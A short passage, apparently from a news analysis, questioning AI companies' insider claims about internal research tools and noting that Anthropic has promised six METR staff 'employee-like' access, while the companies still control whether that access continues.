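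But insiders also have shares to sell and models to promote, and they can choose what to disclose. Google DeepMind's recent results suggest that impressive internal tools may matter less than insiders think. Tadepalli notes that its latest models compete with the best, although its figures on automated research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers, which may provide more evidence. According to Mother Jones, the companies still decide whether such access continues.
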